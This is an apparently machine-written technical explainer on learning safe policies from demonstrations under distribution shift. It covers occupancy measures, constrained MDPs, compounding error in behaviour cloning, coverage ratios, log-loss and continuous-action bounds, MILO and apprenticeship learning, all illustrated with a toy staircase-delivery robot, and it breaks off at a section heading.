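# Learning safe policies from demonstrations when conditions change

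## Demonstrations, policies and the kinds of shift

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from recordings of someone who already acts well. The recordings are called demonstrations, and the person or system recorded is the demonstrator (many papers write "expert"). *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes several early successes, including ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University. Its neural network, with one hidden layer of five units, learned to turn images into steering commands and later drove a vehicle across North America. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) contrasts imitation learning with reinforcement learning, in which a person scores the agent's behaviour with rewards. In imitation learning, the person instead shows the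 behaviour, and the agent learns from the difference between the demonstration and what it does.

Demonstrations have a second use, which matters more for safety. A record of someone acting safely gives grounds for forbidding some actions an agent might otherwise take, but the agent will work in conditions the record does not contain. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that robots outside the factory, such as delivery robots, inevitably meet situations that nobody could list in advance. The definitions that follow use an imaginary indoor delivery robot as an example.

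### The model

The robot carries parcels along a corridor that passes the top of a staircase. It has two states, *corridor* and *landing*, and starts in the corridor. There it can take the *detour*, which keeps it in the corridor, or the *shortcut*, which puts it on the landing. On the landing its only action is *return*, which brings it back to the corridor. The shortcut saves time and earns a reward of 2; the other two actions each earn 1.

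This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write as a list of six things:

$$M = (S, A, P, \rho, r, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The starting state is drawn from the distribution $\rho$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

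A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted return is the reward it can expect in total, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

The quantity that does most of the work in this field is the occupancy frequency, the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits a state and takes a given action there:

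$$x_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

At each step the robot is in one state and takes one action, so step $t$ adds exactly $\gamma^t$ to the total occupancy over all state-action pairs. The occupancies therefore sum to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$ for any policy. If the robot always takes the detour, the occupancy of (corridor, detour) is 10. If it always takes the shortcut, it alternates between the two states, and the occupancies are 5.26 for (corridor, shortcut) and 4.74 for (landing, return).

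Return is linear in these numbers. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. Multiply by $\gamma^t$, add up over time, swap the order of the two sums, and the result is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The detour policy earns $10 \times 1 = 10$. The shortcut policy earns $5.26 \times 2 + 4.74 \times 1 = 15.26$. (Some texts multiply the occupancies by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to one. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, do this, but their formula for the return then omits the division by $1-\gamma$ that it needs.)

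Not every set of ten units is achievable. Visits to a state must come from the start or from a previous state:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a')$$

For the landing under the shortcut policy, this equation is $4.74 = 0 + 0.9 \times 5.26$. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations belong to some policy, and dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers that policy (where the total is zero, any action will do). *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) states this correspondence for tasks of fixed length. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a point in a region with flat sides, which is why so many methods in this area reduce to linear programming.

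Rewards and limits often depend on a few measured properties of a situation, such as speed or distance to the stairs. These are features, collected in a vector $\phi(s,a)$, and their expected discounted totals are the feature expectations:

$$\mu(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\, \phi(s,a)$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = w \cdot \phi$, then $J(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same expected return under every such reward, even an unknown one. Feature matching relies on this fact.

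A constrained MDP adds one or more costs $c_i$, each with a limit $d_i$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Each limit adds one linear inequality. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for tasks of fixed length, the occupancies of the safe policies still form a convex polytope, a shape with finitely many flat faces and no dents.

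Suppose each step on the landing has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is 2. Always taking the shortcut has a cost of 4.74, which exceeds the limit, while always taking the detour has no cost but earns less reward. The best policy takes the shortcut with probability 5/18 each time it is in the corridor. This policy meets the limit exactly and earns a reward of 12.22. Such randomness is normal. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained MDPs with the result that a finite problem has an optimal policy that does not depend on the time step but may have to randomise.

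### Three changes between demonstration and deployment

Suppose a careful demonstrator drives the robot and always takes the detour, and the robot learns to copy this perfectly. Three things can change once the robot works alone. It might start on the landing instead. The floor might be wet, so that the robot slides onto the landing on one detour in five. Or it might get a new errand where the parcels are on the landing, so it earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends there and nothing elsewhere.

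| Situation | Occupancy of corridor | Occupancy of landing | Return of the copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Starts on the landing | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wet floor | 8.47 | 1.53 | 10 |
| New errand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The different start is a case of covariate shift because the states met in deployment have a different distribution from those in the demonstrations, while the right action in each state stays the same. The toy landing has only one available action, but a real one would have several, including driving forwards down the stairs, and the record contains no action there to copy. The return column doesn't show any of this, since it stays at 10 while the robot spends time at the top of a staircase.

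Authors disagree on what the term covers. A robot can reach an unfamiliar state because someone put it there, or because it made a small mistake and drifted. Osa and colleagues use the term broadly, for any mismatch between the demonstrator's states and the learner's. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, emphasizes drift and gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to observations no demonstration contains. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wibowo, Santos and colleagues call something a shift only when a mechanism that generates the data has changed, such as the starting distribution. They treat gaps caused by the learner's own policy as a problem of data coverage. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) uses the term for a dataset in which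 every action is the demonstrator's but the states appear in the wrong proportions. The broad sense is more useful for safety, because an undemonstrated state is equally dangerous however the robot got there. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because a different start happens once per episode, whereas a robot's own errors can compound.

The wet floor is a dynamics shift. The same action in the same state now has different consequences, so $P_{\text{deploy}}(s' \mid s,a) \ne P_{\text{demo}}(s' \mid s,a)$. A dynamics shift usually causes covariate shift too, as the landing column shows, but the two need different remedies. If the robot merely started on the landing, more demonstrations from there would fix the problem. On a wet floor, even correct demonstrations could mislead the robot, because the best action may have changed in the corridor as well. Experimenters often create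 dynamics shifts by changing physical constants. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2025) trained simulated agents with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at 1.0 times (interpolation) and 2.0 times (extrapolation). *Learning When to Stop* (2026) puts no bound on the change in dynamics, but in exchange it lets the agent abstain.

The new errand changes the reward. Occupancies do not depend on the reward, so the copied policy behaves exactly as before and earns nothing, while always taking the shortcut would now earn 4.74. It is unclear whether a policy for the new errand should still avoid the landing, because the recording is the same whether the demonstrator avoided it as dangerous or simply had nothing to fetch there. The avoidance should carry over only in the first case.

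*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) represents all three changes with one "context" parameter that sets the starting distribution, the dynamics and the reward. Wibowo and colleagues add two more sources of mismatch: the way sensors turn states into observations, and the hardware or numerical precision used to run the policy. None of the studies they selected for comparison tested either, and they warn that robustness to one kind of change is no evidence of robustness to another.

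### What a demonstration can limit

The most direct limit requires the learner to act as the demonstrator did in each state the demonstrator visited. In the record, the demonstrator takes the detour in the corridor, so the learner must take it too. This limit is strong in the visited states but doesn't restrict the learner's actions in any others.

A looser constraint requires the learner's long-run totals, its feature expectations, to equal or come close to the demonstrator's, but leaves individual actions free. If the only feature counts steps on the landing, the demonstrator's total is 0 and the learner's must be near 0. This constraint also applies in states missing from the demonstrations, but it protects only what the features measure.

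Demonstrations also narrow the set of plausible rewards. If the demonstrator does at least as well as any alternative, then the true reward must satisfy

$$\sum_{s,a} \big(x_E(s,a) - x_\pi(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

where $x_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy. In the example the inequality for the shortcut policy says that ten times the detour's reward must be at least 5.26 times the shortcut's plus 4.74 times the reward for returning. A great many rewards pass, including one that is zero everywhere, so the evidence leaves a set and does not pick out a member.

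The rewards given at the start (1 for the detour, 2 for the shortcut) fail the test, because under them the demonstrator gives up 5.26 of return. If those rewards are known to be right, the demonstrator is probably obeying a restriction that the reward does not include, most likely to avoid the landing. Inferring regions to avoid in this way requires a known reward and a demonstrator who visibly passes up a gain. A region's absence from the recording is weaker evidence on its own, since a demonstrator also stays away from places that are harmless but useless.

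### Safety on average and safety in every state

The limit in a constrained MDP applies to an expected total. Zhao and colleagues set against it a stricter version, the state-wise constrained MDP, in which the cost of every single step must stay below a threshold $w$:

$$c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Their example is a robot that may release a glass only above a stable surface. A policy that performs well on average over many glasses can still break one.

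In the corridor, a policy can meet one standard and fail the other. The policy that takes the shortcut with probability 5/18 meets its limit of 2, but it has a more than 99% chance of crossing the landing within twenty steps. If the landing is forbidden, only a policy that always takes the detour is safe. State-wise safety requires every forbidden pair to have zero occupancy.

There are standards in between, such as a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, which is one of seven that *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares. That probability is never larger than the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so a small enough limit on expected visits also keeps the probability within its limit. This requires an undiscounted count. With a discount of 0.9, a visit at step 22 counts for less than 0.1, so a policy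 that is certain to fall down the stairs at that step satisfies a discounted limit of 0.1.

State-wise safety is also much more fragile than average safety when the dynamics change. If the floor is only slightly damp, so that one detour in a thousand ends in a slip, the occupancy of the landing rises from 0 to 0.009. That breaks the state-wise guarantee, though it is too small to exceed any reasonable limit on the average. Even the properly wet floor, with an occupancy of 1.53, stays within the average limit of 2. Robust MDPs, which plan for the worst dynamics in a given set, can use either standard, so a claim that a policy is "safe" under changed conditions means little unless the reader knows which standard applies.

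### What most methods assume

Nearly all methods assume that the demonstrator is safe, but "safe" is ambiguous in the way just described. Someone who is safe on average may well cross the landing occasionally. If the demonstrations include such a crossing, a method that treats every recorded state as permitted will permit the landing.

Most methods also assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Osa and colleagues describe the assumed demonstrator as optimal, or at least "good". The demonstrator has to be compared only with other *safe* policies, because the careful demonstrator in the corridor is far from optimal if the shortcut is allowed. A method that overlooks this will mistake caution for a preference for longer routes. Osa and colleagues add that many methods assume a single demonstrator, and two people with different habits can look like one person with inconsistent habits.

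The remaining assumption is that the recording contains the states and actions that mattered, in a form the learner can reproduce. A humanoid robot, for example, may be physically unable to perform a movement captured from a person. Hidden causes are a worse problem. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) constructs a one-step task in which a wind that no agent observes blows in a quarter of the demonstrations and three quarters of deployments. The demonstrated states have the right distribution and errors have no time to accumulate, so there is no covariate shift to correct. The paper proves that a class of methods for correcting covariate shift returns the same policy as plain behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the demonstrator's action from the state. Longer recordings under the same conditions would not help, because they would still not include the wind.

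## How far demonstrations cover the states an agent reaches

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning with the recorded states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the right answers. From a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, training picks the one with the fewest wrong answers on the $N$ recorded pairs:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(s_i) \ne a_i\}$$

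In most supervised learning, a low error rate on held-out examples is good evidence of a low error rate in use. That evidence is weaker for cloning, because the policy's actions affect which states it meets next. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. A driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a moment ago, so a network that receives the previous action as an input can score very well on recordings just by repeating it. On the road, if the car brakes once by mistake, that action becomes the network's next input, and the car keeps braking.

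Spencer and colleagues disagree with earlier researchers, who blamed such failures on the learner mistaking correlations for causes. They argue that the learner could observe every relevant variable in those experiments, so a flexible enough clone with enough data would have learned the right rule. They accept that cloning would fail, no matter how much data it had, if a cause were hidden, like the unobserved wind described earlier.

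### How errors compound

Theorists usually study this problem in tasks with a fixed number of steps $T$, no discounting, and a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. They also assume that deployment has the same dynamics and starting states as the demonstrations, so any shift in the states comes from the learner's own mistakes.

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone would act differently in the state the demonstrator reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these over the task. Until its first mistake the clone behaves exactly like the demonstrator, so it meets the same states. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that the recordings may offer no guidance, and the clone may pay the full cost for the rest of the task, which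 is at most $T$. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\, T \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

This quadratic growth is the compounding error that Ross and Bagnell (2010) identified in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100. A policy that fails at every step also has a total loss of 100, so the bound excludes no policy.

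The worst case in the derivation can occur. Suppose the delivery robot has a third state, the foot of the stairs, where every step costs 1 and from which it cannot return. Any wrong action in the corridor sends it there. If the clone errs independently on one step in a hundred, it has a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps, and its expected extra cost is about 37. Suppose instead that the task starts at a charging dock, and the clone always leaves the dock the wrong way and falls, but would make no other mistake. Its average error rate on the demonstrator's states is still 0.01, but its extra cost is the full 100. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), Ross and Bagnell's analysis already shows that three states are enough for quadratic growth.

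The bound can be much tighter if errors are rare on the states the *learner* reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the learner's own states then gives an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$. When a mistake costs 1 and has no further consequences, $u = 1$ and the bound is 1 instead of 100. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) presents an algorithm that aims for a low error rate on these states by collecting the demonstrator's corrections there. But $u$ is small only where mistakes are recoverable. Nobody can take over after the robot has fallen down the stairs, so in that case $u$ is close to 100 and the bound is again too loose to be useful.

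### Coverage as a ratio

Held-out error measures the clone on the demonstrator's states, so the useful quantity is how far the learner's states differ from those. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, averaged over the $T$ steps, with $d_E$ for the demonstrator. The coverage ratio is

$$C = \max_s \frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s)}{d_E(s)}$$

If the clone errs in state $s$ with probability $e(s)$, its error rate on its own states is

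$$\sum_s d_{\hat\pi}(s)\, e(s) = \sum_s d_E(s)\, \frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s)}{d_E(s)}\, e(s) \;\le\; C\varepsilon$$

Putting $C\varepsilon$ into the linear bound gives the result Spencer and colleagues prove for cloning, that the extra cost is at most $\min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon)$. They print the older quadratic theorem with $\varepsilon$ measured on the learner's states, which looks like a slip, since they measure it on the demonstrations in their own theorem. If the demonstrator spends 1% of the time on the landing and the clone spends 5%, then $C = 5$. With $u = 1$ and the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$ as before, the bound is 5.

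If the demonstrator never visits the landing and the clone sometimes does, the ratio is infinite. The clone's behaviour on the landing then does not affect $\varepsilon$, so the clone could take the worst possible action there every time and still score perfectly. Collecting more recordings of the same kind or giving some of them extra weight would not help, because none of them includes the landing.

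A finite ratio doesn't guarantee that the record contains the state. If the demonstrator is on the landing for one step in 10,000, a record of 1,000 independently sampled steps has a 90% chance of missing it. The ratio also depends on the trained policy, so nobody can compute it when deciding how many demonstrations to collect. And a change in deployment can make the ratio infinite even if the learner makes no mistakes, as the wet floor did for the delivery robot.

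A careful demonstrator stays well away from danger. This makes the recordings safe to imitate, but it also means they contain little or nothing about how to behave near danger.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the class $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy and whether the coverage ratio is finite.

In their "easy" regime, the class contains the demonstrator's policy. With unlimited data the clone's error rate falls to zero, and an infinite ratio does no harm because the clone never makes the mistake that would take it to a new state. They argue that the standard benchmarks belong to this regime. In 2021 they trained clones on 25 recordings each for seven simulated control tasks, and the clones nearly matched their demonstrators on most of them. The clone scored 3,258 against the demonstrator's 3,554 on Hopper, a one-legged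 robot, and 4,605 against 4,487 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Good scores on such tasks are therefore poor evidence that a method can handle compounding errors.

In the "hard" regime, the ratio is infinite and the policy class does not contain the demonstrator's policy, perhaps because the robot lacks a sensor that the demonstrator relied on. Some error is then unavoidable however much data there is, and it can lead to states missing from the demonstrations. In the worst case, the $\varepsilon T^2$ penalty is inevitable unless the learner can consult the demonstrator again.

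A "Goldilocks" regime lies between these. The policy class is still inadequate, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. Plain cloning has the $TCu\varepsilon$ bound here, but a learner with a simulator can do better by weighting each demonstration by $d_{\hat\pi}(s)/d_E(s)$, so that the training error matches the error on the learner's own states. The weights and the policy depend on each other, so the algorithm (ALICE) repeatedly runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the ratios, and retrains. If the estimated ratios are off by $\gamma$ on average, the extra cost is at most $Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma)$, without the factor $C$.

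Cloning already did so well on the standard benchmarks that they left no room to demonstrate the gain. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice. That seems optimistic when the states are dangerous, because the ratio is finite only if the demonstrator visited them.

### Cloning with log-loss

Foster and colleagues reply that the quadratic penalty often results from how theorists measure error. Suppose a clone makes 100 mistakes over 100 runs of 100 steps each, an error rate of 1% per step. If each run contains one mistake, every run may be ruined. If all 100 mistakes fall in the same run, only that run is ruined, and the average extra loss per run is at most 1, even though the error rate per step is the same.

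A more informative measure is $p$, the probability that the clone disagrees with the demonstrator *anywhere* in a run. The two policies visit the same states until they first disagree, so if the demonstrator is deterministic, $p$ is the same whichever of them is in control and needs no correction for a change of distribution. If total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the clone's expected total reward is at most $Rp$ below the demonstrator's.

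Cloning with the logarithmic loss controls $p$ directly. Instead of counting wrong answers, it chooses the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

over $n$ recorded runs. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so this policy is the one that makes the complete recordings most likely. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

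$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The length of the task enters only through $R$, which equals $T$ if each step can earn up to 1. The penalty is then linear in $T$. With 1,000 candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, 848 recordings are enough to keep the loss to 0.1 per step, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

The argument also bounds the probability that the clone enters a forbidden state, provided the demonstrator never enters one. The clone can then do so only in a run where it has disagreed with the demonstrator, so the probability is at most $p$. With those 848 recordings, $p$ is at most about one in ten, which is a much weaker guarantee than safety in every state.

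The linear bound holds only if $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy, which places it in the easy regime. It describes how fast the error falls in that regime with a limited number of recordings. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step. With a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic penalty returns. Finally, the demonstrator must be deterministic. If it randomises, some tasks need on the order of $T^2$ recordings, though the number becomes linear in $T$ again under a further condition, roughly that no single action changes the eventual outcome by much.

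When the policy class does not contain the demonstrator's policy, the result depends on how one measures the mismatch. If we know only that the best candidate has a per-step error rate of $\varepsilon$, ordinary cloning can still incur the old penalty, on the order of $RT\varepsilon$. A stricter measure, which compares the probabilities of whole runs, avoids the extra factor of $T$.

Foster and colleagues (2024) scaled rewards in their experiments so that the total did not depend on task length. The clone's loss then did not grow significantly with task length on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex policy. Each clone had the same network architecture as its demonstrator, so the experiments met the first condition by design and do not test what happens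 when it fails.

### Continuous actions

The log-loss argument counts an action as either right or wrong, so if the demonstrator steers at 10 degrees and the clone at 10.01, the clone's action counts as wrong, although the difference is usually harmless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner given $n$ exact samples of a function with limited slope can bring its average error down to about $1/n$ and still have zero chance of getting a new value *exactly* right, however large $n$ becomes.

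The log-loss theorem therefore does not rule out much worse results for continuous actions. Its bound multiplies the reward range by a probability of disagreement, which may stay at 1 for a rich class of continuous policies. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible but leaves a small error at every step, so performance then depends on how these errors develop.

How far demonstrations cover the states an agent reaches depends on the system's stability. Simchowitz and colleagues call a system exponentially stable if the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, after a possible initial increase. Their main theorem shows that small mistakes can still lead to large errors in such a system when the learner returns a "simple" policy. A simple policy depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness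 it adds has the same distribution in every state. A standard network that predicts one action at a time, with or without fixed Gaussian noise, fits this description.

The theorem concerns a family of tasks that are stable both when left alone and under the demonstrator's control. From $n$ demonstrations, a learner can bring its error on the demonstrator's states down to order $\varepsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$, where $s$ and $k$ reflect the smoothness and dimension of what it has to learn. Yet for any algorithm that returns simple policies, some task in the family has an execution cost of at least

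$$c_1 \min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; c_2\}$$

where $c_1$ does not depend on $n$ or $T$, and $c_2$ depends only on how smooth the policy must be. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. If $\varepsilon_n = 1/n$, every 14 extra steps double the number of demonstrations needed to keep this bound where it was. It makes no difference whether the algorithm clones actions, infers a reward, or even knows the true cost, so long as it has only the demonstrations to learn from.

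The core of the proof is a pair of two-dimensional systems, each with its own demonstrator. The demonstrations lie on a line along which both pairs look identical, and a small error elsewhere in the task pushes the learner sideways off that line. Matching the demonstrator on the line cancels an interaction between the two directions, which in one of the systems was what kept it stable. With the construction's free parameter set to 0.2, the sideways error is then multiplied at every step by

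$$|1.2 + a| \ \text{ in one system and } \ |a - 0.95| \ \text{ in the other,}$$

where $a$ is the strength of the learner's sideways correction. One demonstrator uses $a = -1.2$ and the other uses $a = 0.95$, and each removes the error in a single step. The recordings do not reveal which is correct, and no value of $a$ keeps both factors below 1. The best compromise, $a = -0.125$, makes the error grow by 7.5% per step in both systems. Doing nothing at all would have been stable in either one, but it would not have imitated the demonstrator.

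The relevant stability is therefore that of the environment combined with the learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if this combination is exponentially stable, the execution error is at most a constant multiple of the training error, whatever the length of the task. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies with this property, but the property can't be checked from demonstrations alone.

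If the environment is unstable when left alone, the lower bound rises to order $2^T\varepsilon_n$, again up to a cap, even though the demonstrator keeps the system stable. An initial error of 0.001 can then reach order 1 in ten steps. This bound holds for every policy, including those with memory or abrupt changes in behaviour, but it requires the number of state dimensions to grow slowly with $T$.

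Simchowitz and colleagues also tested common methods on a simulated version of their stable construction. As plain cloning trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policy performed worse when executed. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped them out. Among the learned policies, those outside the simple class did best. Diffusion policies, which sample actions from a flexible distribution that depends on the state, did better than plain cloning, and committing to several actions at a time ("action chunking") did better still. Simchowitz and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence. It is an open question how many real tasks resemble the bad construction, since their theorems describe the worst task in a family, and the walking robot on which Foster and colleagues saw no growth also has continuous actions.

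Broader demonstrations are a more dependable remedy. Suppose that at every step after the first, the demonstrator's states are spread over a solid region, with a probability density that varies gradually and little probability near the edge. Suppose also that the demonstrator stabilises the system and that both policies are smooth and deterministic. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that once the training error is small enough, plain cloning has an execution cost of at most a constant times $T$ times that error, plus a term for the states near the edge. This holds even if the environment is unstable by itself. In the two-system example, spread-out demonstrations would include states off the line and so would show which correction the demonstrator uses.

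Adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions can produce this kind of spread if the actions can push the system in every direction. Near a hazard such as a staircase, someone has to decide how much noise is acceptable.

### Transition data from other policies

The lower bound for stable systems relies on the learner not knowing the dynamics, but the learner can get information about them without the demonstrator. Any record of a state, an action and the next state provides some, even if the action was poor. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) combines a small set of demonstrations with a large set of such records, collected by worse policies.

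Their method, MILO, first fits a model $\hat P$ of the dynamics to the transitions. It then builds a penalty $b(s,a)$ that is large where the transitions are sparse and the model is unreliable. In practice they train several networks and use the largest disagreement between any two as the penalty. Finally, MILO looks for a policy that resembles the demonstrator inside the model:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P,\,\pi}\big[f(s,a) + b(s,a)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\big[f(s,a)\big]$$

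The true cost is unknown, so the maximum over a class of cost functions $f$ selects the one under which the learner performs worst relative to the demonstrator. The penalty discourages the policy from going where the model might be wrong.

The extra data must cover the state-action pairs that the *demonstrator* visits. If $\nu(s,a)$ is the share of the transitions that start with the pair $(s,a)$, the condition in a finite MDP is that

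$$\max_{s,a} \frac{d_E(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)} < \infty$$

This ratio does not involve the learned policy, so a designer can estimate it before training. The delivery robot would need transitions that show what happens when it takes the detour in the corridor, but none from the landing, because the penalty would discourage going there. However, without data from the landing, a robot that starts there gets no help. Transitions that showed the return to the corridor would let the model find a way back, but the guarantee neither requires them nor covers this benefit.

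Chang and colleagues bound the extra cost by a sum of two terms. The first is proportional to $T^2$ times the model's average error on the demonstrator's state-action pairs. The second is proportional to $T/\sqrt{n_E}$, where $n_E$ is the number of demonstrated pairs. Only the first term is quadratic in $T$, and it shrinks as the easily collected transitions accumulate. They present this as an improvement on cloning's quadratic bound, but they too assume that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. For a deterministic demonstrator with discrete actions, the later log-loss analysis gives cloning a bound linear in $T$ without any extra data.

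For continuous systems, their theorems assume random noise in every transition. The noise scatters the demonstrator's states, so data that cover those states also cover nearby ones. Without the noise, a learner given only transitions from the demonstrator's state-action pairs could not distinguish the two systems in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, because they are identical along the demonstrated line.

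In 2021, Chang and colleagues gave MILO a million transitions for each of five simulated robots, collected from policies that scored between 25% and 66% of the demonstrator's score. MILO came close to the demonstrator on three robots and beat cloning on all five. They repeated the test with transitions from policies about half as good, and again with transitions from random behaviour. The table gives MILO's score as a fraction of the demonstrator's.

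| Simulated robot | Original transitions | From policies half as good | From random behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Chang and colleagues used the quality of the data-collecting policy as a stand-in for coverage, reasoning that a worse policy visits fewer of the demonstrator's states. The table suggests that this quality is a poor guide to whether the data will be enough. Halving it made almost no difference on Ant but caused complete failure on HalfCheetah. In 2025, Simchowitz and colleagues still listed the amount of data needed to learn continuous control from imperfect behaviour as an open question.

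## Matching the demonstrator's feature expectations

At each stage of training, MILO searches for the cost under which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator. If every candidate cost is a weighted sum of a few known features, this search only has to compare the learner's feature expectations with the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced an algorithm based on that comparison. The learner matches the demonstrator's long-run feature totals instead of individual actions, so it can plan in states the demonstrator never visited. However, the algorithm requires known dynamics, and its guarantee holds only if deployment has the same dynamics and starting states as the demonstrations.

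### The algorithm

The designer supplies $k$ features, each between 0 and 1, and $m$ recorded runs. Nobody has to specify the reward, but it must be a weighted sum of the features.

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging the discounted totals over the recorded runs:
$$\hat\mu_E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t^i)$$
2. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu(\pi_0)$.
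3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin:
$$\Delta = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1}\ \min_{j}\ w\cdot\big(\hat\mu_E - \mu(\pi_j)\big)$$
4. If $\Delta \le \varepsilon$, go to step 5. Otherwise solve the MDP for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, add the resulting policy to the list, and return to step 3.
5. Mix the policies in the proportions that bring their combined feature expectations closest to $\hat\mu_E$.

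The weights in step 3 are a guess at the demonstrator's reward, which makes the method a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The method can still work when the guess is wrong. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that step 3 amounts to training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator from all the learner's policies so far, and that step 4 looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's.

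To run a mix, the agent draws one policy at random at the start and follows it for the whole run. The feature expectations of the mix are then the weighted average of those of its members, and a mix of at most $k+1$ policies is always enough. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, describe how to turn a mix into a single policy with the same feature expectations. If policy $j$ has occupancy $x_j$ and share $\lambda_j$, the single policy is

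$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j\, x_j(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_j \lambda_j\, x_j(s,a')}$$

### The guarantee

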